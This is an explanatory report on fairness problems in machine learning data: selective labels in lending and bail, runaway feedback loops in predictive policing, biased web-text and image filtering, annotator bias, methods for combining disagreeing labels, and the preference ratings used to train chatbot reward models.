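Lenders and employers see outcomes only for the people they accept. This gap in their records is harder to notice than a shortage of faces, which anyone can count. Courts likewise learn whether a defendant comes back for trial only if a judge releases that defendant. Lakkaraju and colleagues gave this problem its usual name in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields where it occurs, including laboratory testing, financial auditing and social media moderation. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that child welfare agencies observe some outcomes, such as a placement in foster care, only for the reports they decide to investigate.

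The people with known outcomes are not a random sample, and they may differ from the rest in ways the records don't show. For example, a judge might release a young defendant with a long criminal record because an employer promised at the hearing to keep the defendant's job open. If the files don't mention the employer, a model trained on them will underestimate the risk posed by young defendants with long criminal records.

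Selective labels can also hide unfairness completely. Suppose a lender approves 40 of the 50 people in group A who would repay, but only 8 of the 20 in group B. The true positive rates are 80% and 40%, a serious failure of equal opportunity. But the lender has repayment records only for applicants it approved. Everyone recorded as repaying was therefore approved, so the measured rate is 100% for both groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, point out that an equal opportunity gap measured this way is always zero, however unfair the lender is.

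Lenders have an old remedy called *reject inference*, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes. They estimate what rejected applicants would have done, or give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble them, and then train on everyone. The estimates bring in errors of their own. Valdrighi and colleagues worked out the effect on a comparison of two groups' base rates:

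measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀)

Here r is the share of a group that the lender rejects, and ε is the average error in the estimates for those it rejects. Suppose the estimates are 10 percentage points too optimistic for both groups, but the lender rejects 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0. The measured gap is then wrong by 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 4 points. The equal errors don't cancel out because estimates make up a larger share of group 1's data.

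Weighting is limited in a different way, because it needs at least a few accepted people of every kind. If a lender has never accepted anyone with a certain profile, there is nobody to give extra weight to. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for a skewed sample often fail in such cases, even if the records contain everything the decision-makers knew.

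Their alternative infers missing labels from the experts' decisions. If many experts would consistently reject a certain kind of case, the method assumes the outcome would have been bad and labels the case accordingly. This is reasonable when the experts are right, but it turns any prejudice they share into training data. The method is therefore a poor choice when the experts may all have rejected the same group unfairly.

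A lender can get real labels instead by approving some applicants it would normally refuse. Valdrighi and colleagues propose an algorithm that encourages this. In partly simulated tests, it did about as well on both fairness and performance as a decision-maker that could see everyone's true label. Some of the extra loans will go bad, and a bank can estimate how much money it will lose on them, but a court can't release dangerous defendants at random to improve its dataset.

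Courts, however, often assign cases to whichever judge is on duty, so chance partly decides whether a defendant gets a lenient or a strict judge. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, a strict judge releases 80, and defendants are assigned to them at random. Researchers can have a model pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 released defendants to detain. That leaves 80 people with known outcomes to compare with the strict judge's 80. If fewer of the model's 80 commit crimes, the model chose better than the strict judge did. The method can only test a model that detains more people than the lenient judge, and it can't show what the 10 people that judge detained would have done if released.

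Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied American bail decisions, partly by using the near-random assignment of judges. In their simulation, following the model's predictions could cut crime by up to 24.8% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the jail population by 42.0% with no increase in crime. The share of Black and Hispanic people in jail could also fall. This is good evidence that a model trained on selective labels can still be useful, but the study relied on having many judges and roughly random case assignment, which a company with one hiring manager doesn't have. Statisticians are still working on the general problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes new methods that Ben-Michael and colleagues tried out on criminal justice data.

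### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Selective labels become harder to deal with when the model's predictions determine which outcomes people see. *Predictive policing* software forecasts where crime will occur so that a police department can send patrols there. Officers record the crimes they come across, and those records go into the next round of training.

Consider two districts with the same amount of crime. In either one, a patrol will find and record a crime on one day in ten. For historical reasons the police start with 6 recorded crimes in district A and 4 in district B. The department has one patrol, which it could send out in two ways. It could divide the patrol's days in proportion to recorded crime, or it could always send the patrol to the district with more records. These are the average results:

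| Days of patrol | Records in A and B, days divided in proportion | A's share | Records in A and B, always the higher district | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 and 4 | 60% | 6 and 4 | 60% |
| 100 | 12 and 8 | 60% | 16 and 4 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 66 and 44 | 60% | 106 and 4 | 96% |

Under the second rule the gap grows every day, and by the end the records make it look as if nearly all crime happens in district A. The first rule never corrects the original error, although it looks more careful. The patrol spends 60% of its days in district A, so 60% of the crimes it finds are there, which seems to confirm the forecast.

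In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed the first rule mathematically. They treated the records as coloured balls in an urn, with one colour per district. Each day someone draws a ball to decide where the patrol goes, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour if the patrol finds a crime. When the districts have equal crime, each should get 50% of patrols, but the process doesn't move the shares towards that figure. The long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting numbers. If district A starts with 6 records and district B with 4, A ends up with 60% of patrols on average, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. If each district starts with one record, every final split is equally likely.

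The model errs more when the districts' crime rates differ even slightly. Suppose a patrol finds crime on 10% of days in one district and 11% in the other. The second district should get about 52% of patrols, but Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run it will get all of them. Each small surplus of records brings more patrols, which produce a larger surplus.

Reaching that long-run result can take a very long time, though. If the two districts start with equal numbers of records, the ratio of the second district's records to the first's grows roughly as the tenth root of the growth in the first's, so the second district would reach a 90% share only after billions of recorded crimes. Larger differences in crime speed this up, as does dropping old records, which real systems do. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn with estimates of daily drug use in two Oakland districts and removed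 1% of the balls each day. Within 1,000 simulated days, the district with more drug use was getting every patrol, although its correct share was 56.7%.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac had already run such a test on PredPol, a widely used commercial system whose developers had published its algorithm. Given Oakland's police records of drug crime, the algorithm would have sent officers almost exclusively to poorer neighbourhoods with mostly minority residents, although estimates based on public health surveys suggested that drug use was much more widespread. Lum summarises the study in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), written for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a research organisation.

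PredPol argued that its software cannot be biased in this way because it doesn't use data on race (The Markup, 2021), but this overlooks how much a location reveals about race. A stronger objection is that survey estimates are a rough guide to where drug crimes happen. The group answers in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the feedback loop doesn't depend on those estimates. Even if the police began with a representative sample of crime, sending patrols where crime is forecast would make the records unrepresentative.

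Developers of PredPol's method also ran a randomised trial, comparing days when the algorithm chose the patrol areas with days when human analysts did. They found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between the two. But Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that the trial did not examine where patrols became concentrated after long use. The trial also shows only that the software was no worse than the analysts, whose own choices may have been affected by a feedback loop.

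Semsar and colleagues tested that possibility for Baltimore. They simulated 300 days of patrols using real crime records, and compared PredPol with short-memory and long-memory versions of "hot spots" policing, an older method that maps where recorded crimes cluster. They ran eight scenarios, varying the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents reported crimes. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of them, and in five it had the smallest gap between the average police presence in Black and white neighbourhoods. But its patrols became more uneven across neighbourhoods in all eight scenarios, compared with six for short-memory hot spots policing and three for the long-memory version.

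PredPol shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when the simulation used only aggravated assaults, but mostly towards white neighbourhoods when it used all types of crime. This shows that such loops don't always hurt the same group. It is weaker evidence about Baltimore itself, because the simulation treats the city's recorded crimes as all the crime there was and so cannot reveal any bias already in the records.

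Ensign and colleagues also proposed a repair that changes the training data, not the forecasting software. If the patrol goes to district A 90% of the time, the department should discard the records of 90% of the crimes it discovers there and 10% of those it discovers in district B. If the two districts have equal crime, each contributes 9% of all discoveries to the training data (0.9 × 0.1). In the Oakland simulations, this brought the forecasts close to the correct shares. Crimes that residents report don't need the same treatment, because residents can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby.

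The repair assumes that patrols and residents both record crime at its true rate, which is doubtful. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, collects evidence that policing changes both kinds of record. Arrests in New York for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 after the police changed their priorities. In Milwaukee, minority neighbourhoods made an estimated 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. Discarding the right proportion of the crimes that patrols discover would not correct for these missing calls.

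### Filtering text and images for large models

Unlike a lender with too few labels, builders of large language models can copy billions of web pages, and they choose their training data mostly by discarding pages. They use automatic filters, so a crude rule can remove much of some group's writing without anyone deciding to.

Google's C4, a collection of English web pages used to train many language models, left out any page containing a word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, 2021) used a statistical model to estimate each page's dialect and found that the filter had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Pages mentioning gay or lesbian people were also especially likely to be removed. The researchers read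 samples of the removed pages and found that 36% of those containing "gay" and 22% of those containing "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual.

Many builders have since turned to *quality classifiers*, models that score each page by its resemblance to text someone has chosen as good. For GPT-3, OpenAI's examples of good text included Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt that filter and applied it to American high school newspapers. It gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. These differences are hard to justify on grounds of quality, because the filter's scores did not match other sensible measures of it, such as whether news sources were factually reliable.

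Builders of models that learn from captioned images often filter the data with CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. They might keep only the 30% of pairs with the highest scores. *Who's In and Who's Out?* (Hong, Agnew and colleagues, 2024) found that this filter was more likely to discard material related to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men. Some of the groups it removed most often were already scarce in the unfiltered collection, and filtering reduced their share further. CLIP itself learned from an earlier selection of captioned images, so gaps in that selection can carry over into the next model's data.

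Newer collections have moved away from lists of forbidden words, but they still judge a page's quality by how closely it resembles chosen examples. DataComp-LM (2024) kept the 10% of pages scored highest by a classifier, whose examples of good text were answers to instructions and popular explanations from Reddit. This probably produces a more helpful chatbot, but it favours a narrow style of writing even more than the GPT-3 filter did. The clearest improvement is across languages. FineWeb2, which Hugging Face released in full in 2025, covers more than 1,000 languages and sets filtering thresholds separately for each, so that a rule tuned on English doesn't discard good pages in Thai. Meta CLIP 2 (2025) similarly selects image captions in over 300 languages. Neither approach protects English dialects, because the filters still treat English as one language.

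A builder can check for this with little effort by comparing the share of pages removed for each dialect or topic, as Dodge and colleagues did, and then reading a sample of the removed pages. The builder has to do this before deleting the pages.

### When more records make things worse

If a model performs badly on some group, the usual advice is to collect more data about that group, which is good advice when the labels are right, as with Suresh and Guttag's heart-attack model. In *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) tested what happens when the labels are wrong.

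Li and colleagues began with American census records from 1994, which show whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. About a third of the men and a tenth of the women did. The researchers imagined a builder who uses income to stand in for something else, such as a person's skills. To create the true labels, they randomly chose women below the income line and changed their labels to positive until the rate for women matched the rate for men. They left the recorded labels unchanged, so those labels missed many women whose true labels were positive.

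The experiment used *active learning*, in which a program chooses which records are worth labelling next. It began with labels for 10 people and added one at a time until it had 200. Li and colleagues compared five ways of choosing, three of them designed to reduce unfairness, and repeated the experiment on 10 random splits of the data.

The clearest case involves fair active learning, a method that selects records to improve both accuracy and fairness. As labels came in, the gap in accuracy between men and women shrank when measured against the recorded labels but grew when measured against the true ones. The recorded labels also made the model seem more accurate for women when it was really less accurate for them.

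A third of the women are truly positive, but only a tenth are recorded as positive. A model that marks every woman negative therefore agrees with 90% of the women's recorded labels but is right about only two-thirds of the women. A method that helps the group with the lower measured accuracy may then help men instead of women.

The same thing happened with 1,471 Twitter posts that people had labelled as offensive or not. Each recorded label came from the annotator with the largest bias against African American English, and each true label came from an earlier project in which annotators were told to consider context. More labels again reduced the measured gap between dialects and widened the true one. In both experiments, the method that looked fairest on the recorded labels was the least fair on the true ones.

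These tests were deliberately hard. The census labels were artificial, and few projects would take every label from the most biased person available. The results are still a strong reason to check the labels before paying for more of them, especially if a program will use those labels to decide whom to sample, though Li and colleagues don't conclude that collecting data is useless. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* similarly advises hospitals to find out whether a gap in performance is real before choosing a remedy. Finding out usually requires experts in the field and sometimes a dedicated study.

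### Reweighting, collecting or keeping records for testing

If the labels are reliable, a builder with too few records from one group has three main options, and the best one depends on how few there are.

*Reweighting* makes each record from an underrepresented group count for more in training. Suppose group B is 30% of the population but only 100 of 1,000 records. Giving its records a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 0.78 restores the right proportions. This requires no new records, but the data still includes only 100 people from group B, and any oddities among them now count three times as much. An overall average estimated from the 1,000 weighted records is only about as precise as one estimated from 690 unweighted records sampled in the right proportions.

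Reweighting helps when a group has enough records to learn from but makes up a small share of the total. It doesn't correct a sample that is missing people for reasons related to the outcome. In the disease example, 67% of group B's records would still be positive whatever weight the group as a whole received.

*Targeted collection* is better when more records would make the model more accurate for the group. A builder can test this by training once with half of the group's records and once with all of them. If the group's error rate is noticeably lower with all the records, adding more will probably reduce it further. If the rate hardly changes, the errors are more likely to come from the features or the labels. The new records also have to come from the people who were missing. A hospital that lacks records of patients with mild symptoms should test some of these patients, since they would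 still be missing if it bought another hospital's records of severe cases.

When records are very scarce, their best use may be in testing. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 80% in a group. With 50 real positives in the test set, the uncertainty is about 11 percentage points either way, so the builder can't tell a good result from a fairly bad one. With 400, it falls to about 4 points. Adding the same few records to a large training set might change the model very little, while leaving them out of the test would hide a serious failure. The *Gender Shades* test set of 1,270 photographs was enough to expose errors that the companies had either missed in their own testing or not made public.

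The builder doesn't have to reserve each record for only training or only testing. In *cross-validation*, the program divides the records into, say, five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been used once for testing. This gets more use out of a small group's records, but it can't reveal anything about people who are missing from the records altogether.

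## Choosing annotators, writing their instructions and combining their answers

Some records already include an outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid. But a social media post or a chatbot's answer has no label until someone writes one, so builders hire *annotators*, people who label examples or rate a model's answers. Builders must decide what to ask, whom to ask and what to do when the answers differ. Any of these choices can make the labels harsher on one group.

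### Asking about facts or about rules

Suppose a school wants a model to spot outfits that break its dress code. It could ask annotators whether each outfit breaks the code, or it could ask only whether the outfit has certain features, such as a short skirt, and have a program apply the code to the answers. Asking about features seems more objective, because annotators just report what they see.

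Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether the two approaches produce the same labels. They invented a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for comments on a forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in meals. For each code they took 2,000 images or short texts and recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Twenty people judged each item without seeing the code, ticking which of the three features were present. The researchers counted a violation if a person ticked any of them. Another 20 people read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer.

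The questions about features produced more violations under all four codes. The difference averaged 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. It was statistically significant for 37.8% of the meals and 3.5% of the comments. Among the meals people disagreed about most, it was significant for 63%.

Counting a violation whenever someone ticks one of three boxes could inflate the total, but it doesn't fully explain the difference, because people who had read the code were also less likely to tick the features themselves, for 11 of the 12 features. Context doesn't fully explain it either, because the labels still differed from the rule judgements when the researchers told people that the clothes were for an office or school but asked only about features. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people who judge a violation give the benefit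 of the doubt. Wrongly finding that someone broke a rule could do more harm than wrongly calling a skirt short.

The researchers then trained the same kinds of model on each set of labels and tested them against people's rule judgements. Models trained on the feature labels were less accurate and falsely flagged more violations under every code. Accuracy fell about as much as it did from adding 20% to 40% noise to the training labels, or from throwing away 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to rule judgements improved accuracy by 5.5% and switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%, though these results varied a lot between training runs.

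The extra harshness of feature labels matters for fairness because it falls mainly on borderline cases, and one group may have more of them. Suppose 10% of group A's posts and 30% of group B's are borderline, and half of these count as violations under feature labels but only a quarter under rule judgements. Using feature labels instead of rule judgements then adds 2.5 percentage points to group A's violation rate and 7.5 to group B's. The effect need not be this uneven. In a preliminary check on the forum comments, Balagopalan and colleagues found that the two models' violation rates differed by 13.5 points for comments mentioning men and 14.6 for those mentioning women.

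Annotators asked whether a rule was broken may give the benefit of the doubt to some groups more readily than to others. Asking only about facts isn't clearly safer. The feature labels were much harsher even for the meal and dog codes, which gave people little reason for prejudice against any group, so the harshness isn't a sign that bias has gone away. It is better to collect rule judgements under conditions that limit bias, for instance by hiding names, although this costs more. The experiment used made-up codes and one pool of online workers, so the size of the gap will differ elsewhere. A builder whose model will enforce a rule should at least test the model on labels from people who were applying that rule.

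### Whom to ask

Whether a post is offensive depends partly on how its writer normally talks, which annotators may not know. Research on this began with *African American English*, a family of dialects common among Black Americans. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that many researchers were using to train detectors of abusive language. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words and trained a classifier on each collection.

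The classifier trained on the smaller collection wrongly marked 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for African American English (94% against 88%), so a developer who compared only accuracy would have thought the model served Black users better.

The researchers calculated those error rates by treating the annotators' labels as correct. To test whether the annotators were part of the problem, they had new people label 1,351 tweets, with five people per tweet under each of three sets of instructions. With ordinary instructions, people labelling tweets in African American English said the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions pointed out the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked people to think about the writer's likely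 race. About 75% of the annotators were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that labels depend on what annotators know about the writer, though it can't show which labels were right.

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) also found substantial racial bias in every collection it tested. Hiring experts did not solve the problem, since a classifier trained on expert labels flagged tweets in Black-aligned English as sexist almost twice as often as tweets in white-aligned English. A group's speech can also look hostile to outsiders for reasons other than dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which a popular toxicity scorer rated many American drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

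Recruiting annotators from the group whose speech the model will judge may not be enough to make labels fairer. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) found that race alone is a poor guide to how someone will label. In the study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. White and Black annotators did not differ detectably in how offensive they found posts in African American English.

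Beliefs mattered more, but mainly for anti-Black posts. People who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to rate these posts as racist, with a correlation of −0.57, or about a third of the variation in ratings. They were also slightly more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, or less than 1% of the variation. Later papers often quote the two results side by side as if they were equally strong. In a second experiment with 571 posts and 173 annotators, conservatives rated African American English as somewhat more offensive, so the link between beliefs and ratings of the dialect is probably real but small.

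More recent work separates the influence of the annotator from that of the text. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, used English and Spanish tweets that six people each had marked as sexist or not. They fitted a model of this form:

log-odds of "sexist" = demographic effects + tweet effect + annotator effect

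The tweet effect measures how sexist a tweet looks to everyone, and the annotator effect measures how strict a person is compared with others in the same demographic group. Black annotators were more likely than white annotators to choose "sexist", with an odds ratio of 5.50. If a white annotator had a 50% chance of calling a tweet sexist, an otherwise similar Black annotator would have an 85% chance. But annotators living in Africa had only 0.06 times the odds of those living in Europe. Together, the two estimates imply that a Black annotator in Africa would be less likely to choose "sexist" than a white annotator in Europe, so they don't show that Black annotators in general are stricter. Men and women did not differ clearly.

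The tweet itself mattered far more. The odds of a sexist label are over 300 times higher for a tweet that looks one standard deviation more sexist than average. An annotator one standard deviation stricter than average raises the odds about 10 times, which is more than the estimated difference between Black and white annotators. Because individual annotators vary this much, a small panel can give erratic labels even if it is balanced by race and sex.

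Demographics still matter. Personal quirks tend to cancel out over thousands of posts and many annotators, but a bias shared by most of the panel does not, and it can decide how borderline posts are labelled. It is often better to recruit for relevant experience than for race. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) cites a project on tweets about gangs, in which people from the communities concerned drew on their own experience and labelled differently from graduate students. For posts in a dialect, a builder can ask applicants to explain a few typical phrases and hire those who understand them.

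### Pay, time and guidelines

Even well-chosen annotators will make mistakes if they have to hurry. None of the experiments above varied pay or time limits, so they can't show how much these matter, but low pay per post can force annotators to rush. If a company pays 5 cents per post, an annotator has to label 300 posts an hour to earn $15, which leaves 12 seconds for each. That is enough time to notice a swear word, but often too little to work out whether the writer is attacking someone or greeting a friend.

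Hurried mistakes can be unfair even when they are completely random. Suppose annotators give the wrong answer on 10% of posts, whoever wrote them. Group A writes 1,000 posts, of which 200 are offensive, and group B writes 1,000, of which 20 are. The table shows what the annotators flag:

| | Offensive posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Harmless share of flagged posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 180 | 80 | 31% |
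| Group B | 18 | 98 | 84% |

The error rates are equal, but most of group B's flagged posts are harmless. Group B's flagged total is also almost six times its true number of offensive posts (116 instead of 20), while group A's is too high by less than a third.

Vague instructions cause a different kind of error, because annotators fill the gaps with their own assumptions. If the guidelines ask only "Is this offensive?", some annotators will answer for themselves and others for an imagined stranger. Sap and colleagues' dialect experiment suggests how much wording can matter. When asked whether a tweet in African American English was offensive "to you", annotators given the ordinary instructions said it was in 27% of answers, compared with 42.5% when asked whether it could be offensive to anyone. That difference is larger than the effect of pointing out the dialect.

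Before writing guidelines, a builder should decide whether the labels will apply one policy or record a range of opinions. A policy needs definitions and worked examples, including harmless uses of slang and of slurs that a group has reclaimed. The builder can have several people try the guidelines on the same 50 posts, discuss where they differ, and rewrite whatever caused the confusion. If the aim is to record opinions, this process would do harm by training annotators out of the differences the builder wants to measure. Sap and colleagues point out that even some older collections with detailed definitions of abuse had labels that were biased against African American English.

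Annotators also need to know the language well. In the sexism data, 64% of the people labelling Spanish tweets lived in Spanish-speaking countries, but only 24% of those labelling English tweets lived in English-speaking ones. Many of the others may speak excellent English but still miss idioms. A 2018 abusive-language dataset relied on annotators in Venezuela, and its creators did not consider whether this affected the labels.

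Paying annotators for their time instead of per item removes the reward for rushing, and a "can't tell" option lets them avoid guessing. The builder should also save the exact wording of the question and an anonymous identifier for each annotator. Without these, nobody can tell whether a harsh label came from the post, the question or the annotator.

### When annotators disagree

Suppose a pool of annotators labels a post that mocks a community. Members of that community make up 20% of the pool, and 90% of them call the post offensive, compared with 30% of the other annotators. Overall, 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 90% = 42% of the pool call it offensive, so a majority vote labels it harmless. In the training data, it then has the same label as a post that nobody minded. At these rates, the majority would call the post offensive only if the mocked community made up more than a third of the pool.

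In practice, only a few people label each item. A panel of three drawn at random from this pool will label the post offensive 38% of the time, and about half of these panels include nobody from the mocked community. Two nearly identical posts can easily get opposite labels because different people labelled them, which gives the model contradictory examples to learn from.

Training on the average label instead of the majority vote keeps some information about disagreement. But a post that divides annotators along group lines can have the same average as one that 42% of each group calls offensive. The two posts might need different decisions, and distinguishing them requires the individual labels.

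Majority voting works well when a question has a right answer and people make mistakes independently. If each annotator is right 70% of the time, a vote of three is right 78% of the time and a vote of five 84%. Content moderation often doesn't meet these conditions, and when annotators disagree with one another, no classifier can agree with all of them. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a test in which a toxicity classifier scored 0.95 on a common measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score fell to 0.73 when researchers compared the classifier with the views of individual annotators as well as the majority.

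#### Keeping each annotator's labels

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues took the majority vote after training the model instead of before. They used 27,665 posts from Gab, a social network, which 18 annotators had labelled as hate speech or not, with about three labels per post. Their best model had one shared part that processed the text and 18 small output units, one for each annotator. The shared part learned from every label, while each output unit learned only from its own annotator's labels. For a new post, the model predicted all 18 annotators' answers and took a majority vote.

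They compared this with a model trained on majority labels. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged posts that are really hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flags. The new model scored 59.5 and the majority-label model 57.3, and training took only two minutes longer. Training a separate model for each annotator did worse, at 53.5, because some annotators had labelled too few posts. On a second dataset, about emotions in Reddit posts, the new method did better than majority-label training for only two of six emotions. After the researchers dropped annotators with no more than 1,000 labels, it did better for four, though the ranges of scores still overlapped. The gain in accuracy is therefore modest and depends on having many labels from each annotator.

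The predicted answers also show where annotators are likely to disagree. If a share p of the predicted annotators call a post hateful, p(1 − p) measures how divided they are, from 0 when they all agree to 0.25 for an even split. On the Gab data, this averaged 0.05 when the model's final answer was correct and 0.17 when it was wrong. The post in the example would score 0.24, so a platform could send it to a person instead of deciding automatically. If the platform goes by the majority vote, the post still counts as harmless.

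A variant groups annotators by how often they agree with each other and models each group instead of each person. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports better results from this than from majority labels or one model per annotator. The method can find like-minded annotators without data on their race or age, which is useful given the evidence that individuals differ more than demographic groups do.

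#### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues have the model's builder state explicitly whose ratings should count. Their model predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment, and the builder specifies a jury, for example six men and six women, split evenly among four racial groups. The program repeatedly draws juries of annotators who fit the specification, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of those averages. It can also find the smallest change to the jury's makeup that would reverse the decision.

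If the jury in the example gives half its seats to the mocked community, the average becomes 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 90% = 60%, and the post counts as offensive. In a trial, 18 moderators of online communities chose juries with 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset's own pool would have produced, which changed 14% of the classifications. The model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts one rating for everyone.

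The trial shows that the choice of jury matters, but it can't show that the moderators chose well. A platform that wants to remove fewer posts could as easily pick a tolerant jury. The predictions also depend on having enough labels from each kind of juror. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on five datasets. Jury learning was often among the second-best, but it did much worse on the largest dataset, which covered toxic comments. The paper's own method, which sends each annotator's data to parts of the network that specialise in certain demographic groups, did best on that dataset but worse on safety ratings, where demographics predicted little. Jury learning is still the clearest option for a builder who can defend a particular jury in public, because the choice is written down where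 others can dispute it.

#### Evening out the results

The methods so far deal with differences between groups of annotators. When annotators share a bias about the people they are judging, voting can make it worse, because adding voters makes the majority more likely to choose the label that annotators slightly lean towards. Suppose annotators call a borderline post offensive 45% of the time if it is in standard English and 55% of the time if it is in a minority dialect, a gap of 10 points. A majority vote widens the gap to 15 points with three people, 19 with five and 69 with 101.

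In *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) proved that if enough annotators are reliable for both groups, the gap in the combined labels approaches the gap in the true labels as the crowd grows. Majority voting can widen the gap in small crowds, and it did so in their simulation with fewer than 15 annotators. Few datasets have 15 labels per item. The example with 101 voters does not contradict the proof, because if the posts are really harmless, most annotators in that example are wrong about one of the dialects.

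Their remedy, FairCrowd, starts from an estimate of the probability that each item is positive, given its votes. Normally the cutoff is 50% for everyone. FairCrowd raises it for one group and lowers it for the other:

cutoff for group 1 = 1/2 + β/(2π₁)
cutoff for group 0 = 1/2 − β/(2π₀)

Here π₁ and π₀ are the groups' shares of the items. The program picks the β that brings the two rates of positive labels within a chosen tolerance of each other with the least loss of accuracy. If the groups are equal in size and β is 0.1, the cutoffs are 60% and 40%. With five equally weighted votes, many items will fall exactly on the 60% cutoff, so the program labels some of those at random to meet the tolerance.

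On real data about defendants, online comments and hate speech, FairCrowd matched or beat an older label-flipping method. Requiring stricter equality between groups usually lowered the F1 score, but on the defendant data the score for majority voting hardly changed. Because FairCrowd enforces demographic parity, it introduces errors if one group's posts really are offensive more often. It also does not help annotators whom the majority outvotes.

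The table applies all of these methods to the post that 42% of the pool calls offensive.

| Method | Result for the post | What someone has to assume or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the whole pool | Harmless | There is one right answer, and most people find it |
| Keeping each annotator's labels, then voting | Harmless, but with a warning that opinion is divided | When a divided post should go to a person |
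| Jury with half its seats for the mocked community | Offensive | Who belongs on the jury |
| FairCrowd | Depends on how often posts about each group get flagged | Posts about both groups should be flagged equally often |

A sensible default is to store every annotator's label and combine the labels as late as possible. The builder can then try several rules for combining them on the same data and see whose views each rule leaves out.

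### Ratings that train language models

Disagreement matters just as much for chatbots, whose developers train them partly on people's preferences. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. From many such choices, the developer trains a *reward model*, which gives every answer a score, and then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. A common formula for the reward model is

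probability of choosing answer A over answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the two scores. The formula has no term for who is choosing.

Suppose answer A contains a joke that the larger group of raters likes and the smaller group finds insulting, while answer B is plain. The larger group, 80% of the raters, chooses A 70% of the time, and the smaller group chooses it 10% of the time. Overall, A wins 58% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it 0.32 higher than B. A chatbot that always gives the higher-scoring answer will tell the joke to everyone, including people in the smaller group, which prefers B 90% of the time. Its answer matches 58% of the raters' choices. Giving each group its usual favourite would match 74%, but that requires knowing or guessing each user's group, and guessing brings back the problem of stereotypes.

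Averaging also hides how strongly people feel. A rater who slightly prefers the joke and a rater whom it deeply offends each contribute one choice. Raters who label more items also have more influence, unless the developer adjusts for it. The 18 annotators of the Gab posts labelled an average of about 4,800 posts each, with a standard deviation of about 3,200. Adding raters won't cancel out a habit they all share, and style can sway all of them. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an experiment by Hosking and colleagues in which people judged confident-sounding answers to be more accurate than hesitant ones with the same number of errors.

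*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) is a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers in 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. It links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it and includes samples that match the census in Britain and the United States. Researchers can use it to see whether a model suits one country or age group better than another. But the average is only 20 people per country, and most countries must have fewer because the British and American samples are large.

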